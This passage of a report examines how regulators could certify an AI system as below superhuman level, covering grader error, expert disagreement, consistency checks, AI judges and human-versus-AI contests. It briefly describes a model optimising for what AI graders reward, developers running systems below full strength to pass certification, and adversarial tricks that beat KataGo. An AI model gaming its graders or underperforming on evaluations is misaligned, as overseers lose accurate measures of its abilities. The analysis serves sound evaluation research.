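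The projects also cover 23 categories of work, and hardly anyone works professionally in architecture, animation and data analysis. A system that scores 41.3% could be worse than the specialist in most categories and still complete more projects than any one person could. To enforce a "most domains" ban, the regulator would need a separate result for each category, but 240 projects provide only about ten per category.

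In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) add that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over the whole job. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and adapt when they change their minds. AI may be worse than people at those parts, but a tester would have to measure them separately before using them to help certify that a system is below superhuman level.

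## When human graders cannot judge the answers

A tester can score a Lean proof or a puzzle game without judging its quality, but a research plan, a legal argument or a company strategy needs a *grader* (the person, program or AI model that decides whether an answer is good). Human graders work well as long as they know more than the system they are grading. When the system is near superhuman level they may not, and their mistakes can then make a strong system look weak.

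### Chess moves, scans and treatments

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim imagines testing chess programs from 1970 onward by asking grandmasters to mark each move. For decades the marks would have ranked the programs correctly. By the late 1990s, the moves that grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won games. A decade later, every engine was better than the best people and the marks would have been meaningless. (Chess testers avoid this because a game produces its own winner.)

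Medicine has no scoreboard that shows whether an AI system is better than doctors. Suppose doctors read 1,000 scans and find 50 cancers. An AI system flags the same 50 and 20 more, in patients whose tumours no human can see yet. If the doctors' readings are the answer key, the 20 extra alarms count as false, so 71% of the system's alarms are correct, compared with 100% of the doctors'. A year later, the 20 patients have visible tumours, which shows that all of the system's alarms were correct and the doctors found only 71% of the cancers. As Manheim points out, someone has to go back and check, and that seems unlikely to happen.

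Treatment recommendations are even harder to judge. If a system recommends a drug that doctors believe will harm the patient, they won't prescribe it, and nobody learns whether it would have worked.

Manheim gives no data on how often this happens, and people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced, such as a clever proof or a simpler program. How badly human grading fails therefore depends on how often graders prefer the system's answer when it is the better one.

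### How grader error changes a score

Suppose a grader compares a system's answers with an expert's, one pair at a time. Let *w* be the system's true win rate, the share of pairs in which its answer is better. Let *q* be the probability that the grader picks the better answer. The system appears to win when it is better and the grader is right, or when it is worse and the grader is wrong:

apparent win rate = *qw* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*)

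| Grader picks the better answer (*q*) | Apparent win rate of a system that truly wins 90% | Apparent win rate of a system that truly wins 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 30% |
| 80% | 74% | 38% |
| 65% | 62% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 54% |

If a grader picks the better answer 65% of the time, a system that wins 90% of comparisons with people will appear to win 62%. If the law bans only systems that *far* surpass people, and the regulator takes that to mean winning 75% of comparisons, this system would wrongly get its certificate.

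If the threshold is a 50% win rate, where the system equals the expert, random grading mistakes can't push a better system below it, but they make a real shortfall harder to prove. For a system whose true win rate is 30%, a tester with a perfect grader needs about 37 comparisons to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that its win rate is below 50%. With a grader who is right 65% of the time, the tester needs about 430.

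When *q* falls below 50%, the order of the two systems in the table reverses. This can happen even with good graders, if they reject answers because they don't understand them. For example, an expert might spot the system's inferior answers 90% of the time but accept its superior ones only 45% of the time, because many of them look like mistakes. A system that truly wins 90% of comparisons would then appear to win 41.5%.

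A tester who knew *q* could reverse the formula and recover the true win rate, but the result depends heavily on *q*. An apparent win rate of 42% means a true rate of 23% if *q* is 65%, and 90% if *q* is 40%. To measure *q*, the tester needs pairs where the better answer is already known, and those are mostly pairs that people can judge. A grader's accuracy on those pairs may be a poor guide to their accuracy on answers beyond human level.

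### How well experts agree

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, drawn from research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein: the field must have regularities that a person can learn, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback. Nobody has had long practice at judging answers that are better than any human could give.

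Even on work at or below human level, experts can disagree so much that their scores carry little information. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated research plans that AI agents had written for a lung cancer study. On average, two experts' ratings of the same plan differed by more than the effect the paper was meant to measure. The usual agreement statistic was negative, which means that ratings of the same plan were no more alike than ratings of different plans. *EuroExec* (2026) tested models on business decisions, and they fell short of expert judgement. The paper acknowledges that another panel of evaluators would have produced different numbers.

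In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) show how much work it takes to improve agreement between graders. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers outside that person's pair agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In 17% of the disagreements, one member of the pair had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they weighted qualities such as importance and novelty differently.

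Discussion can't settle what future experiments will show, although it can correct a misreading. Agreement rose to 68% only among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left a benchmark of 92 pairs, with an estimated human accuracy of 77%.

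The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

This shortfall may not be enough to certify that the system is below superhuman level, because the labels are the researchers' opinions. If the researchers share a mistaken belief that makes 30% of the labels wrong, a system could be right about 90% of the pairs and still match only 60% of the labels.

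In this case the models are probably worse. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the rubric in their instructions prohibited this. Evaluators can see these faults without knowing which proposal is better, but a regulator would still have trouble turning them into a number. Another problem is that the filtering removed the pairs on which people were unsure, where a system with superhuman judgement would have the most to add.

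### Human labels can show "above" more easily than "below"

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) work out what one can prove from imperfect human labels when nobody knows the true answers. Their method applies to classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

How often two people agree limits how accurate they can be. If each is right with probability *a*, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then both are right at least *a*² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so *a* is at most the square root of their agreement rate. For example, if they agree on 81% of cases, each is at most 90% accurate.

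Xu and colleagues assume that when the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the correct answer than to repeat the mistake. Its true accuracy is then at least as high as its agreement with the labels. If that agreement exceeds the upper limit on human accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average person who supplied the labels. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model SemBERT agreed with the labels 91.9% of the time, while the upper limit for people was 90.4%. With 10,000 test questions, this gave 99.99% confidence that SemBERT was more accurate.

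The method can't show that a model is below human level. On a five-way test of sentiment, the best model agreed with the labels 59% of the time, and the estimated upper limit on human accuracy was 66%. The model could still be more accurate than people, because 59% is a minimum for its accuracy and 66% is a maximum for theirs. Human labels could therefore help a regulator refuse a certificate, but to grant one, the regulator would need evidence that the labels were right.

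### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a program can check proofs written in Lean without relying on anyone's opinion. This checker can be far weaker at mathematics than the system that writes the proofs, because checking a step is much easier than finding it. The same approach works for software if someone can write down exactly what the software must do.

If a proof checker accepts a system's proof, the theorem is true as written. The main risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what its author meant, so that the system proves something easier and looks stronger than it is. People can reduce this risk by reading the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

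Rejections are less reliable, because a system may find a proof that it can't write in Lean. A tester who counts every missing formal proof as a mathematical failure could certify a system as below superhuman level when it is already better than mathematicians at finding proofs. Giving the system a separate program to translate its proofs into Lean would help.

Proof checkers also don't grade a result's importance, and they can't grade a program's behaviour in situations its specification doesn't mention. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* warns that models might produce millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand, which would make it very difficult to tell whether the models were acting as intended. Such code could pass every test its users had thought to write.

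### Waiting for the outcome

Evaluators can use real-world outcomes to grade answers that no expert can judge. For example, they can compare a forecast with the actual weather, whatever meteorologists thought of the forecast. Manheim notes that accident counts show self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers.

Checking answers against later outcomes is slow, but archives sometimes remove the delay. A tester can give a system ten-year-old scans and compare its readings with the diagnoses that followed, provided the system didn't encounter those records in training. Archives are less useful for judging treatments, because they contain results only for the ones doctors chose. A controlled trial can test other treatments, but an ethics board is unlikely to approve a trial of one that every doctor on the board considers dangerous.

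A decision can also prevent anyone from finding out whether a prediction was right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a prediction that a suspect would reoffend, which no one can check if the judge jails the suspect.

Some measured outcomes don't reflect the full extent of an ability. For example, self-driving cars obey speed limits, so their accident records don't show whether they could drive much faster and still be safer than people. A slightly superhuman driver and a vastly superhuman one would have similar records.

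In research, outcomes are often themselves human judgements. *TastyBench* tests whether models can predict how quickly papers will gather citations. It finds that frontier models do quite badly and concludes that they don't have superhuman research taste, though it also cautions that citations may be a flawed measure. Citations record what other researchers noticed and valued, so a model that recognised the quality of a brilliant paper its field ignored would be marked wrong.

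*IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar problem on a larger scale. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and the benchmark scored them by how closely they matched the papers that researchers published in 2026. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing their origin gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper. *IdeaTaste* takes this as a sign that the ideas were weaker, rather than good ideas that people had overlooked. That is probably true of most of them, but experts who undervalue unfamiliar ideas would give the same ratings. Only carrying out some of the low-rated proposals could show which explanation is right.

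### Answers that contradict each other

Fluri and colleagues look for mistakes without knowing any correct answers. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the tester can't tell which.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person. In a chess position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who should win. Leela evaluated 200,000 generated positions of this kind before and after such changes. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), the two evaluations differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a real game, Leela put Black's winning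 chances at 68%, then at zero after the move it had recommended. A program that searched deliberately for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed simpler checks. They sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. In some cases, GPT-3.5 was more likely to grant a suspect bail after the testers added crimes to the suspect's history.

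Contradictions set an upper limit on accuracy. If a system gives incompatible answers to 40% of the pairs of questions that a tester tries, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so its accuracy across all the pairs is at most 80%. If people are known to be 90% accurate on the same questions, the system is less accurate than they are. But the tester needs correct answers to establish the 90% figure, and could use those answers to grade the system directly.

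The limit that contradictions place on a system's estimated ability also gets looser as systems improve. Leela's largest contradictions were so rare that they put almost no ceiling on its strength, and giving it eight times as much search cut its failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A regulator who treated each failure as proof that a system was below superhuman level would have wrongly certified one of the strongest chess players in the world as below that level. Passing the consistency checks proves little either, since a system can be consistently wrong.

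### AI graders

AI models can grade thousands of answers for the price of a few hours of expert time. Some only read the answer and judge it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews others that judge through explicit checks, such as running the code they are grading. These checks help most when a fact can settle the question.

AI graders also make errors when no known fact can settle whether an answer is right. *EuroExec* tried one frontier model as a judge and found the same biases that earlier studies had described. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing tests either treat the AI's verdicts as the truth or correct them by rules of thumb. The paper proposes including in the calculation how often the grader passes bad answers and how often it fails good ones. That is the right approach for a certificate, but someone has to measure these error rates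 first.

Automatic graders are usually checked against human judgement. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open scientific problems, compared its automatic grades with the judgements of the scientists whose papers the agents had followed up. Each scientist read three AI-written papers without knowing which model wrote each one. The design is careful and the scientists know their own problems well, but if a scientist disagrees with the grader about an idea the scientist cannot understand, the disagreement counts against the grader even if the grader is right.

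The reference labels may not even come from people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that people scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases. A model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, so the paper's figures mostly show how well one model agrees with another.

Collecting more grades from a biased judge doesn't remove the bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes an experiment in finding the best items in a set with a limited number of comparisons. Choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised the share of the best items found from 50% to only 51%, because it refined a ranking that the bias had made wrong. It helped much more when combined with a statistical model of the judge's bias.

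Testers can also combine several graders. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows that this can correct for the graders' errors even without true labels, as long as those errors are independent after accounting for factors like task difficulty. If three independent graders are each right 65% of the time, their majority is right 72% of the time. But if each accepts a superior answer only 40% of the time, because it looks strange to all of them, their majority accepts it only 35% of the time. AI graders trained on similar text and similar human feedback could easily share such a bias.

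A system may also learn to please its graders. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Pleasing the grader makes a system look more capable than it is, so the resulting error is false refusal rather than false certification.

The most promising use of AI graders is probably to find specific faults for people to confirm. A doctor may be unable to judge a 200-page treatment plan but can verify that page 90 gives the wrong dose. A confirmed fault shows that the system failed, whether a person or an AI found it.

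### Which domains have a grader that can be trusted

| Domain | Grader that doesn't depend on opinion | What it leaves ungraded |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with an exact statement | Proof checker | Which questions and concepts matter |
| Software with an exact specification | Hidden tests and formal proofs | Design, and behaviour nobody specified |
| Forecasts for the next few months | The events | Forecasts for distant decades |
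| Reading medical scans | Later diagnoses | Patients whom nobody follows up |
| Choosing treatments | Controlled trials | Treatments that doctors won't give |
| Company strategy, law and public policy | Rarely any, since nobody sees what the other choice would have led to | Most of the domain |
| Research direction, philosophy and literature | None | Nearly everything |

AI companies can also improve their models most easily in the domains at the top, because a reliable automatic grader can score millions of attempts during training. Baig and colleagues note that most efforts to automate research focus on fields with clear measures of success. Systems will therefore tend to reach human level first in the fields where testers could best have measured a shortfall, and the remaining shortfalls will tend to be in fields that people have to judge.

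Suppose a ban covers 20 domains, and 12 of them have trustworthy graders. If a system has reached the line in 5 of those 12, a tester can firmly establish at most 7 shortfalls. If the law bans systems that reach the line in most domains, certification requires 10 shortfalls, so the other three have to come from fields like strategy and philosophy, which lack trustworthy graders. If the law instead bans systems that reach the line in *any* domain, no system can be certified if even one domain lacks a trustworthy grader.

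A regulator could accept human verdicts in those fields only when the grader names a fault that someone else can confirm, such as an invented legal precedent or a budget that doesn't add up. Current systems still make plenty of mistakes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees. Requiring a confirmable fault would prevent graders from failing an answer because it was unfamiliar. It would also increase false refusals, because a dull strategy or a mediocre novel can be clearly worse than an expert's without containing an error anyone could point to.

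## Contests against the best human players

The rules of chess determine the winner without a grader, so a game can help show which player is stronger even if neither can judge the other's moves. A contest also provides a human baseline, since the people who enter have often trained for years and badly want to win. A regulator is unlikely to find better conditions for comparing people with machines, but most of the famous matches were too short to prove much by themselves.

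### How many games a comparison takes

Chess federations rate players with a formula devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected share of the points is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Equal players expect 50% each. A player rated 400 points higher expects 91%, and one rated 50 points lower (*d* = −50) expects 43%.

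Suppose a system really is 50 points weaker than the world champion. If we ignore draws, it still wins 43% of its games, and a tester has to show that its true win rate is below 50%. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, the number of games is roughly

*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.4285 × 0.5715)) / (0.5 − 0.4285))² ≈ 300

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of false certification, and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of success.

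| How far the system is below the champion, in Elo points | Its expected score | Games needed, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 46% | 1,200 |
| 50 | 43% | 300 |
| 100 | 36% | 80 |
| 200 | 24% | 23 |
| 400 | 9% | 8 |

Draws reduce the role of luck. If half of the games are drawn, the 300 games fall to about 150.

Even 150 games is far more than any champion has played against a machine in a formal match. Garry Kasparov and IBM's computer Deep Blue played six games in nine days in 1997. At that pace, 300 games would take about 15 months. IBM took the same time to improve Deep Blue from the version that lost to Kasparov in 1996 to the one that beat him. Faster games would save time but would favour the machine, because people play worse when rushed.

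### Chess, Go and poker

Deep Blue played two six-game matches at ordinary tournament speed against Kasparov, then the world champion. Kasparov won the first 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996, with three wins, two draws and a loss in the opening game. An improved Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, won the rematch 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997, with two wins, three draws and one loss. Kasparov resigned the second game of the rematch in a position where analysts soon found what looked like a draw, and the extra half point would have tied the match.

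In March 2016 in Seoul, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. Each side had two hours per game, then three extra periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo won the first three games, which decided the match, and Lee won the fourth.

Poker is different because players can't see each other's cards and luck matters much more. In January 2017, a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over 20 days. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers paired the professionals and used the same deals for both, with the sides swapped, so Libratus played against each professional with the cards the other held. The professionals shared $200,000 in prize money based on their results. Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, or about 15 big blinds per 100 hands (the big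 blind is the larger of the two forced bets, here $100).

The last column of this table gives the chance that two equally strong sides would produce a result at least as favourable to the winner. The calculation excludes draws in the board games.

| Match | Result | Chance if the sides were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov against Deep Blue, 1996 | Kasparov won 4–2 | 31% |
| Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997 | Deep Blue won 3½–2½ | 50% |
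| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | AlphaGo won 4–1 | 19% |
| Libratus against four professionals, 2017 | Libratus won by $1,766,250 | 0.02% |

Only the Libratus poker match would satisfy a regulator who required 95% confidence, and it had to be long to do so. After 1,000 hands, a side with Libratus's advantage would still have been behind more than a third of the time.

Later programs provided stronger evidence in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) reports that ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. A player of equal strength would win all 20 about once in a million attempts. At 95% confidence, the program's win rate against them was at least 86%, which corresponds to a lead of more than 300 Elo points. In chess, Manheim points out, people learned how strong programs had become mainly by having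 them play each other.

### Language models at mathematics and programming contests

Since 2025, language models have entered contests in which everyone works on the same problems and the highest score wins.

| Contest | Time | Best human score | AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | two 4½-hour sessions | 42 of 42 | 35 (Google and OpenAI) |
| Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | two 4½-hour sessions | 42 of 42 | 42 (Huawei and Xiaohongshu) |
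| ICPC finals 2025 | 5 hours | 11 of 12 problems | 12 (OpenAI), 10 (Google) |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 | 10 hours | 1.81 trillion points | 1.65 trillion (OpenAI) |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | two days | below OpenAI | first place (OpenAI) |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | 7 hours | 4,300 of 8,300 points | 8,300 (OpenAI) |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is for people under 20. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) reports that models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold level that year, as did 67 of the 630 contestants. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the organisers certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model outside the competition.

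Seven of the 666 contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai in July 2026 got full marks, as did models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*). The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, had a fixed time to answer, and sent their solutions to the organisers for marking. Xiaohongshu said the rules strictly prohibited human help. An investor, Deedy Das, gave the same questions to four other leading models and said they all scored 42, which is full marks.

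With so many perfect scores, the IMO cannot rank these models against the seven students or against each other. Its age limit also excludes nearly all of the world's best mathematicians. Failure at the IMO would have shown that a system was below gifted teenagers, which is more than a ban requires, but a perfect score does not show whether a system is below professional mathematicians.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three. At the 2025 finals in Baku, the best of 139 teams, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 of the 12 problems, according to the results archive CPHOF. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes how several copies of Google's model proposed solutions, ran and tested them, and built on each other's attempts. The system started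 ten minutes late and solved eight problems in its first 45 minutes, including one that no university team solved. It solved 10 problems in all, which would have placed it second.

OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems under the same five-hour limit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, an official ICPC judge evaluated its submissions alongside the human ones. An OpenAI researcher confirmed that the models could run their code but had no internet access (Willison, 2025). The ICPC confirmed that the solutions from Google's entry were correct, but did not check the system that produced them or how Google ran it. That confirmation is enough to establish a success, but a regulator who wanted to rely on a failure would need to know exactly how the company had run the system.

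The ICPC has no 2026 result yet. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* dated the finals 15–20 November 2026, but the ICPC now lists them for 4–9 April 2027.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model specialised for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students, it scored 535.4 out of 600 points, while the best student scored 498.27. Each problem is worth 100 points, so the model led by less than half the value of one problem.

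AtCoder, a Japanese company, invites a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers of any age to its finals, so they are the closest of these contests to a test against the best living experts. In the heuristic division, contestants spend the whole event improving their answer to a single open-ended problem with no known best solution. In 2025, OpenAI's model led for most of the ten hours, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives his margin as about 9.5%.

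As with the FrontierMath teams, a regulator's decision would have depended on whose performance set the threshold, because OpenAI's model finished behind the best human and ahead of all the others. The result was also based on a single problem, and the model might have won on a different one.

Within months, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against 804 people, using about $1,300 of computing. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers of the July 2026 final chose a heuristic problem designed to favour people, and that OpenAI won by a wide margin. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* prohibited overnight submissions and required final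 scoring on new inputs, so nobody could win by fitting a program to the cases used for the provisional ranking.

The algorithm final followed the next day. OpenAI's system solved all five problems, while the runner-up scored 4,300 points, which corresponds to three solved problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with software that let it use more computing power during the contest. The system had no internet access. An OpenAI researcher said that the company could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

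People and AI systems get the same number of hours in these contests, but a company can run many copies of its model at once. A win still counts, because a ban on superhuman AI depends on what a system can do, whether or not the contest was fair. A loss shows only that the system didn't win with the amount of computing power the company chose to use.

### Beating a superhuman Go program with a trick

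A regulator might try to make up for the shortage of human games by having a system play thousands of games against programs whose strength against people is known. This works only if strength is a single number, as Elo ratings assume, so that results against one opponent predict results against others. That assumption usually holds well enough in chess and Go, but it can fail badly.

Wang and colleagues tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which improves its play by examining possible continuations before each move. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then to capture the ring. In these games, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost, often until one move before the capture.

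The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary, which otherwise plays badly.

By the Elo formula, a 97% score puts the adversary about 600 points above KataGo. Amateurs would have to be rated higher still because they beat the adversary, and top professionals would have to be rated below KataGo because they lose to it. But top professionals are far better than amateurs, so no set of ratings can fit all of these results.

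People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage so large that a professional who had it would almost never lose to anyone.

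If a regulator had used a 300-game match against Pelrine to decide whether KataGo was below human level at Go, the results would have been overwhelming statistical evidence that it was. Although the match would correctly show that KataGo loses to Pelrine, the certificate would be false, because KataGo would still beat professionals who hadn't learned the strategy he used. Playing more games would increase the regulator's confidence in the false certificate.

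KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which someone was using the trick. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and in one test it lost all 50 games. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo models given over twice as much of the special training still lost to new adversaries. The researchers then alternated between training attackers and defenders for nine rounds. The final defender coped well with most earlier attackers, but it lost 81% of games at 512 visits to a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with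 a vision transformer did not help either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing only opponents that share its blind spots.

Tseng and colleagues define a demanding standard for superhuman play, under which nobody should be able to make a program commit a losing blunder that a person would avoid. KataGo's weakness means it fails this standard, so one could argue that it isn't really superhuman. The standard is sensible for a system that has to be reliable, such as one that drives a car, but bad for a prohibition. An AI system that could outplan every general would be just as dangerous to generals who didn't know its weakness, and nobody found KataGo's weakness in the years that players used it as a practice partner.

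To avoid mistaking a trick for greater overall skill, a regulator can check whether the person who beats a system also beats other strong players, and whether strong players who don't know the trick also beat the system. Repeated wins with the same trick should count as one discovery rather than hundreds of independent losses.

### Champions who study the opponent

People play better against an opponent once they know how it plays. Kasparov lost the first game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue but none of the other five. In 1997 he asked for records of the new machine's games and didn't get them, so he had to prepare for an opponent he had hardly seen. The poker professionals who played Libratus compared notes each evening and looked for weaknesses in its play.

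Choosing how much preparation to allow therefore partly determines what counts as human level. People meeting a system for the first time may lose to an unfamiliar style they could have learned to handle in a month, and the regulator may wrongly refuse to certify the system as below superhuman level. If they have a year and unlimited practice games, they may find an exploit like the ring used against KataGo, and the regulator may wrongly grant the certificate. A reasonable compromise would be to let some players practice against the system, and also test it against others who haven't seen that practice.

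Systems can also change during a match. IBM's engineers were allowed to adjust Deep Blue between games, and between days of play Libratus fixed weaknesses that the professionals had found. In a match used for certification, the developer would have to keep the system unchanged, or the early and late games would test different systems.

### Systems that enter below full strength

Without search, the version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for the KataGo version they tested. A developer could therefore make the same program superhuman or not by changing one number in its settings.

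Language models allow the same adjustment. Ginsburg reports that a small Nemotron model, after special training, scored 291 points on the problems of the 2025 IOI. The same trained model scored 468 when it could write many solutions, test them and improve them. The gold threshold was 438.3, so whether the model reached gold depended on the software around it.

In every match described so far, the company that entered a system wanted it to win, and IBM, Google and OpenAI had every reason to spend heavily on computing. A developer applying for a certificate would want its system to lose. The public record of matches therefore says little about how such a contest would go. At a minimum, the regulator would have to run the system itself, let it play against copies with larger and larger computing budgets, and enter the strongest version. (Bringing out a system's full ability takes much more than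 computing.)

### Why most work has no championship

A contest like those above needs rules that determine the winner, an event short enough to hold, and people who have trained for it. Most kinds of work lack at least one of these. For example, there are no world championships in treating heart disease or running a ministry. Court cases and debates do have winners, but a judge or an audience chooses them, so the result is only as reliable as their judgment.

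Success in business can be measured without a judge, since companies make profits or go bankrupt. But luck matters in business at least as much as in poker, and nobody can replay the same year of an economy thousands of times with the companies swapped.

Most existing contests are in fields where AI already wins. At least for a leading company's best system, today's contests in mathematics, programming and board games would probably show none of the ten shortfalls that a "most domains" ban requires, and would mainly give the regulator reasons to refuse.

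### What a loss, a draw or a win proves

If an AI system loses a match to top human players, the result can support a finding that the system, at the settings it used, is weaker than those players at that activity. The match must be long enough to rule out luck. Kasparov was probably a better player than Deep Blue in 1996, but his 4–2 win took only six games, which was too few to establish that. To extend the finding to people in general, the tester must also show that the system ran at full strength and that its opponents did not win by relying on a single trick. Even then, the finding establishes only one shortfall in one domain.

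A drawn match can't certify that a system is below superhuman level. If each side wins three games, the system's true win rate could be anywhere from 15% to 85%, which means it could be about 300 Elo points weaker or stronger than its opponent. A longer match narrows the range, but after 500 wins each in 1,000 games, the system could still be about 18 points stronger. That result would be close to proof that the system violates a law banning systems that match people, and it still wouldn't let a regulator rule out a violation of a law banning only systems that beat them.

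If the law requires a system to be below superhuman level at an activity, a won match is enough to refuse a certificate, because the applicant has failed to show that the system meets the requirement. A prosecutor needs stronger evidence, enough to remove reasonable doubt. AlphaGo's 4–1 win would leave reasonable doubt about whether it was stronger than Lee, while ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record leaves almost none that it was stronger than the professionals it played. Both programs could only play Go, so a ban would cover them only if it applied to superhuman ability in any single domain and listed Go as one.

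## Abilities that no test looks for

Capability tests have a problem of *coverage* because they measure only the abilities that their designers thought of. A regulator can hold a Go contest or set a mathematics exam only after someone has decided that Go or mathematics matters. Even a perfect result on these tests establishes no upper limit on the system's other abilities.

How much an untested ability matters to a certificate depends on the wording of the ban. If a law lists 20 domains and bans systems that reach human level in most of them, an ability outside the list can't make a system unlawful, however dangerous it is. Sanders and Casar have no such list, so under either of their definitions, a system could be wrongly certified because the tests missed an ability. Their "broad range of domains or tasks" could include tasks that no benchmark covers, and a system could disempower humanity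 using an ability that nobody had thought to test.

### Two abilities that people noticed late

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Both models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to take control. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found it more capable than earlier ones.

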